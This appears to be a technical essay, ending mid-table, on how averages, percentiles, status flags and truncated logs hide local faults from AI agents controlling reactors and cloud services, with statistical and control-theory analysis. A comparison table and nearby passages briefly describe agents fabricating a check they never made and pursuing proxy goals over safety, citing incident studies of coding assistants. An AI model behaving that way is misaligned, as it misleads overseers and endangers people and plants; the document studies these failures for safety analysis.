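# When correct reasoning over aggregated observations leads AI agents to unsafe actions

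## What the failure is and how it differs from a reasoning error

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about a system, chooses actions and carries them out, often without a person approving each step. Some agents now move valves in chemical plants, and others repair cloud computing services. These systems produce far more measurements than an agent can usefully read one by one, so the agent often receives an average, a total, a status flag or a few lines of text instead. An agent can reason correctly from such a summary and still cause an accident if the summary does not show that one part of the system is failing.

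Suppose a made-up reactor has 100 parallel tubes in which chemicals react and give off heat. Each tube normally runs at 350 °C. The operating rules set a limit of 400 °C for any single tube and 355 °C for the mean of all the tubes. Today tube 37 is at 450 °C and the other 99 are at 350 °C, so the mean is (99 × 350 + 450) / 100 = 351 °C. An agent tasked with raising output sees only the mean temperature. Because the mean is four degrees under its limit, the agent concludes that there is room to raise the feed, and raises it. This puts more reactant into every tube, including tube 37, which is already 50 degrees over the single-tube limit.

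### From the true state to the action

The accident happens in a loop with five parts. The *true state* is the actual condition of the reactor, here the list of tube temperatures x = (T₁, …, T₁₀₀). The *observation map* h is the rule that turns the true state into what the agent sees, here h(x) = (T₁ + … + T₁₀₀) / 100. The result goes into a *state summary*, the text or table in the agent's input that describes the system. The agent makes an *inference* from the summary (there is room for more feed) and chooses an *action* based on that inference. The action changes the true state, and the loop begins again.

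The mean is an *aggregate*, a single value or phrase computed from many observations. Totals, percentiles, status flags and text summaries are aggregates too. Tube 37 is in a *local degraded state*, meaning that part of a system is failing or near its limit while the system as a whole looks normal. The *compatible set* is the set of all states that could have produced what the agent has seen; for a single reading y, it is C(y) = {x : h(x) = y}. A mean of 351 °C fits a reactor with every tube at 351 °C, one with ten tubes at 360 °C and ninety at 350 °C, and the reactor with tube 37 at 450 °C. Extra feed may be acceptable when every tube is near 351 °C but is dangerous when one is at 450 °C, and the agent has no reading that distinguishes the two cases. Knowing that tubes rarely overheat makes the dangerous state less probable but does not remove it from the compatible set.

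The failure starts in the observation map, before the agent infers anything. The map replaces a hundred numbers with their mean, which spreads one tube's excess over all hundred, so the agent never sees the 450.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of an agent's actions, gives the nearest published description of this failure. It points out that an observation can be accurate without identifying the state, and that predictions starting from it can then be consistent with one another but lead to the wrong choice. The survey divides such a system's work into six stages (observation, state and memory, prediction, planning, action, feedback) and assigns each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety becomes corrupted. By that rule the reactor accident belongs to state and memory, because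 the reading of 351 is true and the first error is the estimate that all the tubes are close to it. That label fairly describes the fault inside the agent, but it is a poor guide to the repair, because even an estimator that kept track of every state compatible with the observation could not tell which one was real.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish information that is enough for the task from information that is enough for safety. The mean may well be enough to forecast the reactor's output, but it could never reveal a hot tube. This gap is hard to notice because the agent can perform well for months using only the mean.

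*Belief-State Engine* (2026) instead attributes the weakness of language-model agents to how they record and reason about the past. The usual agent works from a growing text log of its observations and actions. The paper argues that such an agent lacks a sufficient statistic of history, a compact record of everything in the past that bears on the present state. It also argues that reasoning over raw text is no substitute for Bayesian updating, in which the agent revises the probability of every possible state after each reading. On the reactor, updating would help a little, because the agent would assign some probability to a hot tube instead of none. But as long as the hot-tube state and a harmless one keep producing the same mean, further readings of the mean do not change the odds between them.

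### Four other failures that look the same afterwards

A burst tube looks much the same whatever led the agent to raise the feed, and Wang and colleagues warn that a bad outcome alone is not enough to establish which stage failed first. To distinguish the hidden local fault from four other failures, it helps to know whether the reading was accurate and whether accurate readings of every tube would have stopped the agent.

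| Failure | Case on the reactor | Was the reading true? | Would true readings of all 100 tubes have stopped the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden local fault | The agent sees only the mean, 351 °C, and raises the feed | Yes | Yes |
| Invalid inference | The agent sees tube 37 at 450 °C and the 400 °C limit, and concludes that the tube is within limits | Yes | No, it had them |
| Invented fact | The agent sees only the mean, but writes that it checked tube 37 and found 350 °C | Yes | Not reliably |
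| Broken or falsified sensor | Every tube is at 365 °C, but the instrument is stuck at 351 °C | No | Yes |
| Wrong goal | The agent sees tube 37 at 450 °C, expects it to burst, and raises the feed because its reward counts only tonnes produced | Yes | No, it had them |

Invalid inference needs the opposite remedy from a hidden fault. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents built on small Qwen language models, with and without written reasoning before the action. For the agents that acted directly, a table with the correct state in the prompt was not enough for a safe action and did not reproduce the benefit of reasoning. There the information was present and the thinking was missing. With the hidden tube, the most that longer reasoning could produce is a request for the individual temperatures. (Whether an agent that makes no such request deserves to be called a correct reasoner is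 a separate dispute.)

The difference between this failure and inventing facts is smaller than it looks. An agent that writes "the mean leaves four degrees of room" has invented nothing, but one that writes "all tubes are at 351 °C" has invented a fact, even though it may only have meant to paraphrase the reading. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of operational failures in AI coding assistants, found that models confidently described problems that did not exist because their context was stale or unverified. In one incident, the agent relied on an outdated notes file and never retrieved the actual state of the production web page. Comparing the agent's statements with the real files exposes this kind of error. In the reactor case, the same check would show that every statement about the mean was correct.

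In a sensor fault, the reading is false because the sensor is broken or an attacker has altered the reading. Some historical cases fall between a sensor fault and the hidden fault. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators relied on an indicator that detected only whether power had reached a valve, not whether the valve had moved. Such an indicator works correctly but reports the wrong quantity, so it is more like the reactor's mean than a stuck instrument.

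Wrong goals are common in practice. The same study of coding assistants attributes 122 incidents, 22.3% of its sample, to agents that put a proxy measure ahead of correct work, though it allows an incident to have several causes. The reactor failure could also have more than one. If the designers wrote the 355 °C limit into the agent's instructions but left out the 400 °C one, the agent has a defective goal as well as a defective view, and adding 100 temperatures to its input might not change what it does.

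*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives investigators a way to record these differences. It sorts causes into system factors (training, instructions and the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the available information) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors include failures of observation, but only in the sense that an agent overlooked something in its input, and tube 37's temperature was never in the input. The hidden fault therefore belongs under contextual factors, which include poor visibility into tools and inaccessible information, or under system factors if the surrounding code had all 100 temperatures and passed on only the mean. An investigator with only the agent's log would find a true reading followed by a sensible step. To see the fault, the investigator also needs a record of the plant. Ezell and colleagues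 partly provide for this by asking developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

### Leveson's process models

Well before language models existed, safety engineers studied controllers that acted on a wrong picture of the process they controlled. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made this mismatch central to STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general theory of accidents set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012). STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, human or automatic, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. To choose its commands, it needs a *process model*, which contains the current state of the process, the relations that should hold among its variables, and the ways it can change. Process models range from a thermostat's, which holds little more than the room temperature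 and the setpoint, to the very large one needed for air traffic control.

Accidents often happen when the controller's process model does not match the actual process. The Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing that had not happened and shut down the descent engines. A mismatch can lead the controller to give an unsafe command, such as sending more feed to the reactor. It can also lead the controller to omit a necessary command, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. The model may have been wrong from the start, the controller may have updated it badly, or the feedback may be late, false or missing. Leveson cites the systems theory principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

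Her history of control rooms explains why the measuring channel is so often inadequate. Operators once stood beside their machines and could feel vibration and heat. When control moved to a distance, designers had to decide in advance what operators would need to know and build an image of the process for them. If designers had not foreseen a situation, they probably had not provided the readings that would reveal it. An AI agent's state summary is another such image, often made from displays and databases that earlier designers built for people.

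Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, restates the theory for the process industry and expects AI in process control to make these problems worse. One of her cases, the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, is similar to the 100 tubes. Hotspots formed in a reactor that had too few temperature sensors to detect them, and the protective devices worked as designed.

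System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for applying the theory. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draw the control structure, list the commands that could be unsafe, and then work out how a controller might issue each one. For the reactor, the list would include "raise the feed while a tube is above 400 °C". To work out how the agent might issue that command, analysts would have to check what feedback it gets about single tubes, and they would find that it gets none.

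Some evidence suggests that STPA catches problems that older methods miss. Leveson reports a 2022 comparison in which separate expert teams analysed the same unit of a fertilizer plant. One team used HAZOP, the industry's standard hazard study, before the unit went into operation. It produced 436 actions but missed the flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire there. The STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire without knowing about it, using the same kind of design information, fewer than half the people and less than half the time. The HAZOP team had not adequately considered missing feedback, among other things. This is a single comparison, reported by the inventor of STPA, who says that scientific testing in this industry has only begun.

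Researchers applied the method to AI in 2025, though not always with an AI agent as the controller. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), the controller is a human and the AI is part of the controlled process. Barrett and colleagues put automated AI controllers out of scope, but they define such a controller's process model as the understanding of the process that the AI has from its training. That definition can cover only part of a deployed agent's process model. Training can teach the agent how reactors behave, but the agent has to get this reactor's temperature today from the state summary. Barrett and colleagues also observe that a command can be unsafe even when every component in the loop works properly. Simon Mylius had already allowed for language-model agents as controllers in *Systematic Hazard Analysis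 for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

A later study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), distinguishes a controller's process model from its control algorithm, the logic that turns beliefs into commands. In these terms, a reasoning error is a defect in the algorithm, while the hidden-tube failure comes from a defect in the process model that the algorithm could not correct.

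### Where agents hold authority now

The clearest cases of direct control in process plants involve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, usually on a simulator. One such controller has run a purification tower at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, coverage sponsored by ENEOS's project partner, Yokogawa. Operators used to adjust two of the tower's valves about every 15 minutes. Before the controller took over, they spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. The controller works within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms and automatic trips stay active. Yokogawa has also put several coordinated agents in direct control of acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in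 Saudi Arabia, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025).

Automated decision-making is also moving into control rooms. In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that makes recommendations and automated decisions. It had already run a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell expects the platform to widen each operator's area of responsibility, which would make both the operator and the software rely more on summaries. Language models appear to have less control over physical equipment. A speaker in Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* said that generative AI can give plants results and recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control".

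Language models already take actions in computer operations. Microsoft (2026) reported in August that its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, covered more than 3,000 of the company's internal services and had processed over 1.5 million incidents, with up to half resolved without human intervention. Microsoft wrote in October 2025 that the agent by default changes nothing without explicit human approval, but that it can resolve incidents on its own by following a team's written procedures. These procedures can automate any operation available from the Azure command line, and the agent works with resources including databases, storage and load balancers.

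Nine security agencies from seven countries collaborated on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote jointly with Australia's cyber security centre. The risks it lists include process models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety procedures. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) asked in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* whether assurance for networks and cloud services has kept pace with the authority that operators give to agents. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run in a closed loop.

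## How averages, percentiles and status flags hide a local fault

Designers usually have a good reason for the aggregate they choose. The mean temperature tracks the reactor's output, so it is a natural choice for an agent whose job is to raise output, even though it hides a hot tube. Other aggregates leave out different information, and some would have revealed tube 37 at once.

### What each aggregate discards

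The table gives six aggregates for the 100-tube reactor, first with every tube at 350 °C and then with tube 37 at 450 °C.

| Aggregate | All tubes at 350 °C | Tube 37 at 450 °C | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 350 °C | 351 °C | The differences between tubes |
| 95th percentile | 350 °C | 350 °C | The five hottest tubes |
| Median | 350 °C | 350 °C | How far any tube is from the middle one |
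| Maximum | 350 °C | 450 °C | Which tube is hottest, and how hot the others are |
| Flag for "mean below 355 °C" | Healthy | Healthy | Everything except one comparison |
| Flag for "every tube below 400 °C" | Healthy | Unhealthy | Which tube is over the limit, and by how much |

The mean hides slow web requests in the same way. According to Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a service that takes 100 milliseconds on average can easily take 5 seconds on 1% of its requests. Those slow requests account for 50 of the 100 milliseconds, so the other 99% average about 50 milliseconds. A fault can even improve the mean, because failed requests often return quickly. If one request in ten fails after 5 milliseconds and the rest still take 100, the mean falls from 100 milliseconds to 90.5.

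A total hides a fault when the healthy parts make up for the failing one. Suppose a pump sends 100 tonnes of coolant an hour past the 100 tubes, one tonne to each. If the channel beside tube 37 blocks and the pump pushes all 100 tonnes through the other 99 channels, the total stays the same but tube 37 gets no coolant.

Averages over time hide short events. A tube that spends 55 minutes at 350 °C and five minutes at 470 °C has an hourly mean of 360 °C, well under the 400 °C limit that it broke. Google warns that readings of processor load taken over a minute miss even fairly long spikes, and suggests a cheap remedy: measure every second, count how many seconds fall into each 5% band of load, and send only the counts once a minute. The same kind of count across the reactor would read "99 tubes between 340 and 360 °C, one between 440 and 460 °C". That is hardly longer than the mean, and it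 reveals the fault without identifying the tube. (Finer sampling does not cure every case, since some faults leave no trace in the output however often one measures it.)

A percentile leaves out a fixed share of the worst readings, however bad they are. This does little harm when a fault affects many units slightly, but it can hide a fault confined to one unit. If 1,000 servers share the traffic equally and one hangs on every request, only 0.1% of requests are slow and the 99th percentile does not move.

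Engineers often install three sensors and use the median, so that one broken sensor cannot give the controller a false reading. If three sensors at the same point read 350, 352 and 450 °C, the median of 352 correctly excludes the outlier. But if the sensors sit at different depths in a catalyst bed, taking the median hides a hot spot. *Selective and Override Control*, a chapter from a process-control textbook, describes using a "high selector" for such a bed, which passes the highest of three temperatures to the controller because the hot spot damages the catalyst.

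Even the maximum, the obvious choice for the reactor, covers only the tubes that have sensors. Agarwal's patent, *Detection of hot and cold spots in chemical reactors*, warns that sensors placed only along a reactor's length can miss a hot spot off to one side, so the highest reading may be below the true maximum. Sensors also respond slowly, and the spot may be hotter still by the time they register it. Agarwal's design puts at least one sensor in each zone of tubes that should share a temperature by symmetry. It would still miss a fault that affected only tube 37 if the zone's sensor was in a neighbouring tube. A refinery engineer quoted by AFPM, the US refiners' trade association, said "people were not able to sleep" after seeing the new information from thermocouples added to a reactor that had too few.

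The maximum can hide a second fault. While tube 37 is at 450 °C, tube 62 can climb from 350 to 449 °C without changing the maximum.

Status flags lose the most information because they reduce the whole system to one bit. A reactor whose hottest tube is at 399 °C gets the same "healthy" flag as one whose hottest tube is at 350 °C. Short verbal labels have a similar defect. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes among its threats dashboards that describe agents' work in phrases such as "Updating records" and give reading a file the same prominence as running a privileged command. The list of threats was compiled with the help of generative AI and expert review, so it is more a catalogue of plausible risks than a record of incidents.

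### Text cut to fit a limit

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once. In *Log-Insight* (2026), a study of automated fault diagnosis, 50 to 80 lines of raw log filled the 46,000-character limit. A program therefore has to shorten the evidence before the model reads it, and the rule it uses to do so is part of the observation map.

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured what one such rule removed. The agent in the study diagnosed faults on Linux machines by calling tools that listed processes and containers (isolated packages of running software). The code between the tools and the model cut off each result after a fixed length. Over 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the space available to the model. The tools always wrote their fields in the same order,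 so the cuts kept removing the same fields. Among the shortened results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of calls and the list next to it in 99.3%.

The two lists held evidence of different faults. A process that started during the recording appeared in the list that was kept, while a container that was already running appeared only in the list that was dropped. The agent found the first kind of fault in 40 to 55 of 60 runs, and the second in 0 to 24.

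It is less clear that the cut caused this gap. When Sehgal and colleagues put the defect back into a repaired agent, it still named the faulty process in all 15 runs, though it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. That process was so active that it also appeared near the top of other tables. They then used a recording from a production system in which the faulty container did not stand out anywhere else, and the cut removed all 128 records relevant to the fault. The agent was right in three of six runs with whole results and in none of five with cut results. The samples are small, but they suggest that losing one view of a fault matters most when no other view shows it.

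The defect occurs in more than one laboratory's code. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks. One keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and another deletes the middle of any output longer than 20,000 characters. If a list of temperatures ordered by tube number were cut after the thirtieth tube, it would always omit tube 37.

Long-running agents also shorten their own history through *context compaction*, which replaces their accumulated text with a summary. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, the model no longer receives whatever the summary omits. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Scores on benchmark tasks barely changed. If the same holds in a control room,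 an agent is more likely to forget the 400 °C limit than the instruction to raise output, and its production figures would not show that it had forgotten the limit.

Keeping more text does not always help diagnosis. *LogDx-CI* (2026) compared ways of shortening the logs of failed software builds. One method kept every line that contained words such as "error" or "failed". On one log of 10,000 lines, it produced 359,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the models declined to give a diagnosis. For agents that could call tools, summaries written by a small language model worked best.

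### How far one hot tube moves the mean

The mean of 351 °C came from a reactor without noise. Real temperatures vary, and how much they vary determines whether anyone could notice a one-degree rise.

A fault that raises the temperature of one of N units by d raises the mean by d/N, so a 100 °C rise in one of 100 tubes raises the mean by 1 °C. Suppose that each healthy tube also varies independently with a standard deviation of σ = 2 °C. These variations partly cancel, so they give the mean a standard deviation of only σ/√N = 2/√100 = 0.2 °C. If the mean had no other source of variation, the 1 °C rise would be five standard deviations and easy to see.

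But tubes in one reactor share a feed and a coolant, and their temperatures rise and fall together. Averaging does nothing to shrink this shared variation. If it has a standard deviation of s = 3 °C, the standard deviation of the mean is

√(s² + σ²/N) = √(9 + 0.04) ≈ 3.01 °C,

and the hot tube moves the mean by only 0.33 standard deviations. With normally distributed variation, a healthy reactor would exceed the 355 °C limit on the mean in about 5% of readings, and the reactor with tube 37 at 450 °C in about 9%. To move the mean by three standard deviations, a single tube would have to run about 900 degrees too hot.

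Variation shared by all the tubes changes the hottest and median temperatures by the same amount, so subtracting the median from the hottest removes it. In a healthy reactor, the hottest of 100 tubes is typically about 5 °C above the median. When tube 37 is faulty, the difference is about 100 °C. The agent would need only this one extra number in its state summary, provided every tube had a sensor.

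### Many units, each slightly wrong

The hottest tube reveals the fault because 100 degrees is far outside the noise. Earlier, a few tubes might each be only three or four degrees too hot, and healthy tubes also get that hot by chance. Statisticians have worked out when such a fault can be detected at all and which aggregate would detect it.

The model has n units. After rescaling, each healthy unit gives a reading with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fraction n^(−β) of the units is faulty, and each faulty unit reads higher by μ = √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β means fewer faulty units, and a larger r means a stronger fault in each. The goal is to detect whether any unit is faulty.

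Take the sum of the readings, which carries the same information as their mean. The faulty units number n × n^(−β) = n^(1−β), so they raise the sum by n^(1−β) × μ. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √n. Dividing one by the other gives

n^(1/2−β) × √(2r log n).

When β is greater than 1/2, the first factor shrinks towards zero faster than the second grows, so the sum loses all its power as n increases. A sum or mean therefore stops detecting the fault once the faulty units are far fewer than the square root of the total number of units. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) proved that Fisher's method, a classical way of combining evidence from many tests, fails in the same range.

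Other tests can still succeed there, up to a limit that the mathematician Yuri Ingster found. Detection is possible when r is above

- ρ*(β) = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4;
- ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

Below this boundary, no test does better than guessing when n is large. The boundary for the maximum is (1 − √(1 − β))² over the whole range, so the maximum does as well as any test when β is at least 3/4, and worse when β is smaller and more units are faulty. The table applies these formulas to a million units. Shifts are in standard deviations of one unit's noise, and the last column shows how much a fault just at the limit of detection changes the sum.

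| β | Faulty units in a million | Smallest shift the best test can detect | Smallest shift the maximum can detect | Effect on the sum, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 251 | 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.59 | 3.59 | 0.01 |

One test that reaches Ingster's boundary without knowing β or r in advance is *higher criticism*. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young researcher who was proud to have found 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey's statistic compares the two numbers. Donoho and Jin extended it from the 5% level to every level α up to a chosen maximum and took the largest value of

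√n × (fraction of units significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

On the reactor, about two healthy tubes in 100 should be more than 4 °C above normal by chance. If eight are, that count is 3.8 standard deviations above the expected number, even though none of the eight is remarkable alone. If each of the eight is 5 °C too hot, the mean across all 100 rises by only 0.4 °C. The test can detect some faults that are too weak to locate.

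These boundaries describe what happens as n grows without limit, and they make the subtler test look better than it is on systems of ordinary size. Donoho and Jin calculated that, for one weak fault inside the detectable region, the expected signal would still be below the alarm level with ten billion units. With 100 tubes, the maximum and a count of warm tubes would probably do nearly as well as the subtler test.

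A whole-system aggregate is the right choice when the fault is widespread. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, showed that a test based on the sum of squared readings is essentially the best available in that case (β ≤ 1/2). To detect a single faulty unit, the same test needs a shift on the order of n^(1/4), while a test based on the largest reading needs only about √(2 log n). With a million units, those are roughly 32 and 5 standard deviations.

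### Faults that cluster

The faulty units considered so far could be anywhere. Many physical faults are easier to find because they affect neighbouring units together, as when debris in the coolant warms one corner of a reactor.

Suppose the tubes form a 10 × 10 grid and a 3 × 3 block of them is 3 °C too hot. The mean of all the tubes rises by only 0.27 °C. Each tube's reading has noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so each warm tube is only 1.5 standard deviations above normal, and the maximum probably looks ordinary too. But averaging the nine warm tubes reduces the noise to 2/√9 = 0.67 °C, so their mean is 4.5 standard deviations above normal. Nobody knows in advance which block to average, so a *scan statistic* averages each of the 64 possible 3 × 3 blocks and reports the most extreme result. Chance alone would rarely push any block's mean as high as 4.5 standard deviations.

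*Exact Asymptotics for the Scan Statistic and Fast Alternatives* (2014) calls scanning by far the most popular approach to local anomalies, though it takes a lot of computation when the blocks can have any size. Scanning works on stretches of time as well as regions of space. *Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network* (2010) showed that for many kinds of network, scanning comes close to the best performance any method could guarantee. It also found that the difficulty comes mainly from not knowing the cluster's location, and much less from not knowing its shape.

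### False alarms from watching every unit

Checking each tube separately increases the chance of a false alarm. If the alarm sounds when a tube is 6 °C (three standard deviations) above the median, a healthy tube sets it off in 0.135% of readings. With 100 healthy tubes, at least one sets it off in about 13% of rounds of readings. At one round a minute, that is seven or eight false alarms an hour.

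In theory, raising the threshold to 8.4 °C cuts the false alarms to about two a day and would still catch tube 37, which exceeds it by more than 90 degrees. In a real plant, however, a broken thermocouple that reads 450 °C looks just like a hot tube to anyone watching the maximum. Healthy positions can also differ permanently, and the engineer quoted by AFPM treats a spread of 10 °F (5.6 °C) across a reactor as normal. The threshold then has to be set relative to each tube's own usual temperature. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, describe a similar problem with gene data, where the observed spread often differs from the theoretical one. They rescaled the readings before testing them.

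Too many alarms can hide a fault, just as a mean can. The team that ran Bigtable, a storage system at Google, had alarms tied to mean performance, and the slowest 5% of requests dominated that mean. The alarms went off so often that engineers frequently missed the few problems that affected users. The team temporarily switched its target to the 75th percentile, turned off the email alerts and used the time this freed up to fix the underlying faults. The coarser aggregate helped because the engineers already knew about the slow requests. An agent that joined later and saw only the 75th percentile could not have detected them.

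### When pooled measurements find the fault

Several well-chosen aggregates can identify a single faulty unit using far fewer numbers than there are units, so aggregation does not always hide a local fault.

Group testing dates from 1943, when the US Army was screening recruits for syphilis. Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from many men and testing the mixture. A negative result cleared the group, and only members of positive groups needed individual tests. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the theory that followed. If one person in 100 is infected, Dorfman's method needs at most 20 tests, ten for pools of ten people and ten for the members of the positive pool. Repeatedly halving the positive group finds the infected person in at most seven. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because six yes-or-no answers have only 64 combinations, and any of the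 100 people could be the infected one.

The same trick works with the reactor's averages. Each tube's number can be written in binary, as a sum of some of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and each of these seven values gets a pool of the tubes whose sums include it. Tube 37 is 32 + 4 + 1, so it belongs to the pools for 1, 4 and 32. For each pool, subtracting the average temperature of the tubes outside it from the average of those inside cancels the shared variation and leaves noise of about 0.4 °C. With tube 37 at 450 °C, the difference is between +2.0 and +2.7 °C for the pools that contain it and between −1.6 and −2.0 °C for the other four. The values of the three positive pools add up to 37, so the seven differences identify the hot tube, which a single average could not reveal.

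*Compressed sensing* generalises this from yes-or-no answers to quantities. Each measurement is a weighted sum of all the unknown values, often with random weights, and a few such sums are enough to recover the values accurately if nearly all of them are zero. For the reactor, the unknown values would be each tube's departure from normal.

Both methods depend on faults being rare. Aldridge and colleagues report that once about 37% of the units are faulty, no pooling scheme that guarantees a correct answer can use fewer tests than testing each unit. They also warn that in real blood tests, a large volume of healthy blood can dilute an infected sample until the test misses it, which is the same d/N effect. Pooling the reactor's temperatures gives the agent fewer numbers to read, but every tube still needs its own thermometer.

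Locating a hot tube from the seven averages also requires that only one tube is hot. If tubes 1 and 6 are both 100 degrees too hot, each of the pools for 1, 2 and 4 contains exactly one of them. The same is true if the hot tubes are 2 and 5, or 3 and 4. All three reactors produce the same seven averages.

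## When two plant states give the same readings

The three reactors with different pairs of hot tubes produce the same averages at one moment. But a plant's state changes over time, and two states that give the same readings now may give different ones ten minutes later. For example, two thermometer readings a minute apart are enough to calculate how fast a tube is heating, while a single reading is not. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out when a record of readings is enough to recover the whole state of a system.

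### Kalman's rank test

Kalman's test applies to linear systems, which follow two equations:

x' = Ax and y = Cx.

The state x is a list of n numbers, such as each tube's departure from its normal temperature. The matrix A gives the rate of change of each number, x', as a weighted sum of all n numbers. The matrix C is the observation map in linear form, and turns the state into the readings y. (A known control input, such as a planned change of feed, adds a term to the first equation, but anyone who knows the input can calculate its effect and subtract it.)

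A system has *state observability* if its readings over some finite time determine the full state at the start. If the readings contain no noise, the record gives the reading itself, Cx, then its rate of change, CAx, then the rate of change of that, CA²x, and so on. After the first n of these, the rest are combinations of earlier ones and add nothing. Stacking the n matrices gives the observability matrix

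O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹],

where each semicolon starts a new row. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent of one another, so the rank of O counts the independent facts about the state that the readings can ever supply. The system is observable exactly when the rank is n. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, gave an equivalent form of this test and credited the underlying concepts to Kalman.

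When the rank is less than n, some nonzero pattern v satisfies Ov = 0. Adding any multiple of v to the state x leaves every present and future reading unchanged, so x + cv stays in the compatible set for every number c, however long the agent watches.

### Two reactors and one mean

Consider two identical reactors, each in an unstable balance. If one gets slightly too warm, its reaction speeds up and gives off more heat, which warms it further. If it gets slightly too cool, the reaction slows and the cooling continues. Let x₁ and x₂ be their departures from normal in °C, each growing at a rate of 0.1 per minute, and suppose that the agent sees only the mean:

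x₁' = 0.1x₁, x₂' = 0.1x₂, y = (x₁ + x₂)/2.

Here C = [0.5 0.5] and CA = [0.05 0.05], so

O = [0.5 0.5; 0.05 0.05].

The second row is a tenth of the first, so the rank is 1 even though the state has two numbers. The hidden pattern is (1, −1), which means one reactor is too hot and the other is too cold by the same amount.

The mean m and the difference d = x₁ − x₂ follow separate equations, m' = 0.1m and d' = 0.1d, so the difference can grow without affecting the mean. If the reactors start at +0.5 and −0.5 °C, they are at ±0.5e^(0.1t) °C after t minutes, which is ±1.4 °C after 10 minutes, ±3.7 °C after 20 and ±10 °C after 30, while the mean stays at exactly zero.

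A competent controller can bring the reactors close to +0.5 and −0.5 °C. Suppose they start at +1 and 0 °C, and the agent adjusts a coolant supply that affects both equally. It sees a mean of +0.5 °C and quickly brings it to zero, which leaves the reactors near +0.5 and −0.5 °C. From then on the difference grows, and the coolant cannot change it. Gilbert analyzed the same arrangement as a control problem, with one input driving two identical systems. The controller can steer either system but not both independently, because the difference between them evolves regardless of the input.

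If an agent sees only the mean temperature of 100 identical tubes, the rank of O is still 1, and 99 independent temperature patterns are hidden. Heat flow between neighbouring tubes would not reveal them, because one tube gains the heat another loses and the mean stays the same.

### Almost identical reactors

No two real reactors are exactly alike. If the growth rates are a and b, then

O = [0.5 0.5; 0.5a 0.5b],

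and its two rows are independent whenever a and b differ at all. A difference in the ninth decimal place is enough to restore full rank. This is the weakness that Krener and Ide (2009), in *Measures of unobservability*, set out to repair: the rank test gives only a yes or no, without measuring how observable a system is.

A better measure is the *observability Gramian*,

W = ∫ e^(Aᵀt) CᵀC e^(At) dt,

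where the integral runs over the period of observation and ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. For a starting pattern v, the number vᵀWv is the total squared effect of v on the readings during that period. If a pattern barely affects the readings, noise hides it. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, put this exactly: when the readings carry random noise of unit variance, the covariance matrix of the best estimate of the starting state is W⁻¹. The smallest eigenvalue of W therefore belongs to the pattern that the readings reveal least well.

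Suppose the first reactor's deviation grows at 0.100 per minute and the second's at 0.101. Over 30 minutes, the eigenvalues of W are about 1,032 and 0.0058. The larger eigenvalue belongs to a pattern close to (1, 1), which the mean shows well, and the smaller to one close to (1, −1). Their ratio is about 177,000, so the uncertainty in the second pattern is about 420 (the square root of the ratio) times that in the first.

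The table shows this in degrees for reactors that start at +0.5 and −0.5 °C, assuming that the mean is read once per minute and each reading has an independent random error of 0.1 °C.

| Second reactor's growth rate, per minute | Rank of O | Change in the mean after 30 minutes | True difference after 30 minutes | Standard error of the best estimate of that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1 | 0 °C | 20.1 °C | Unlimited |
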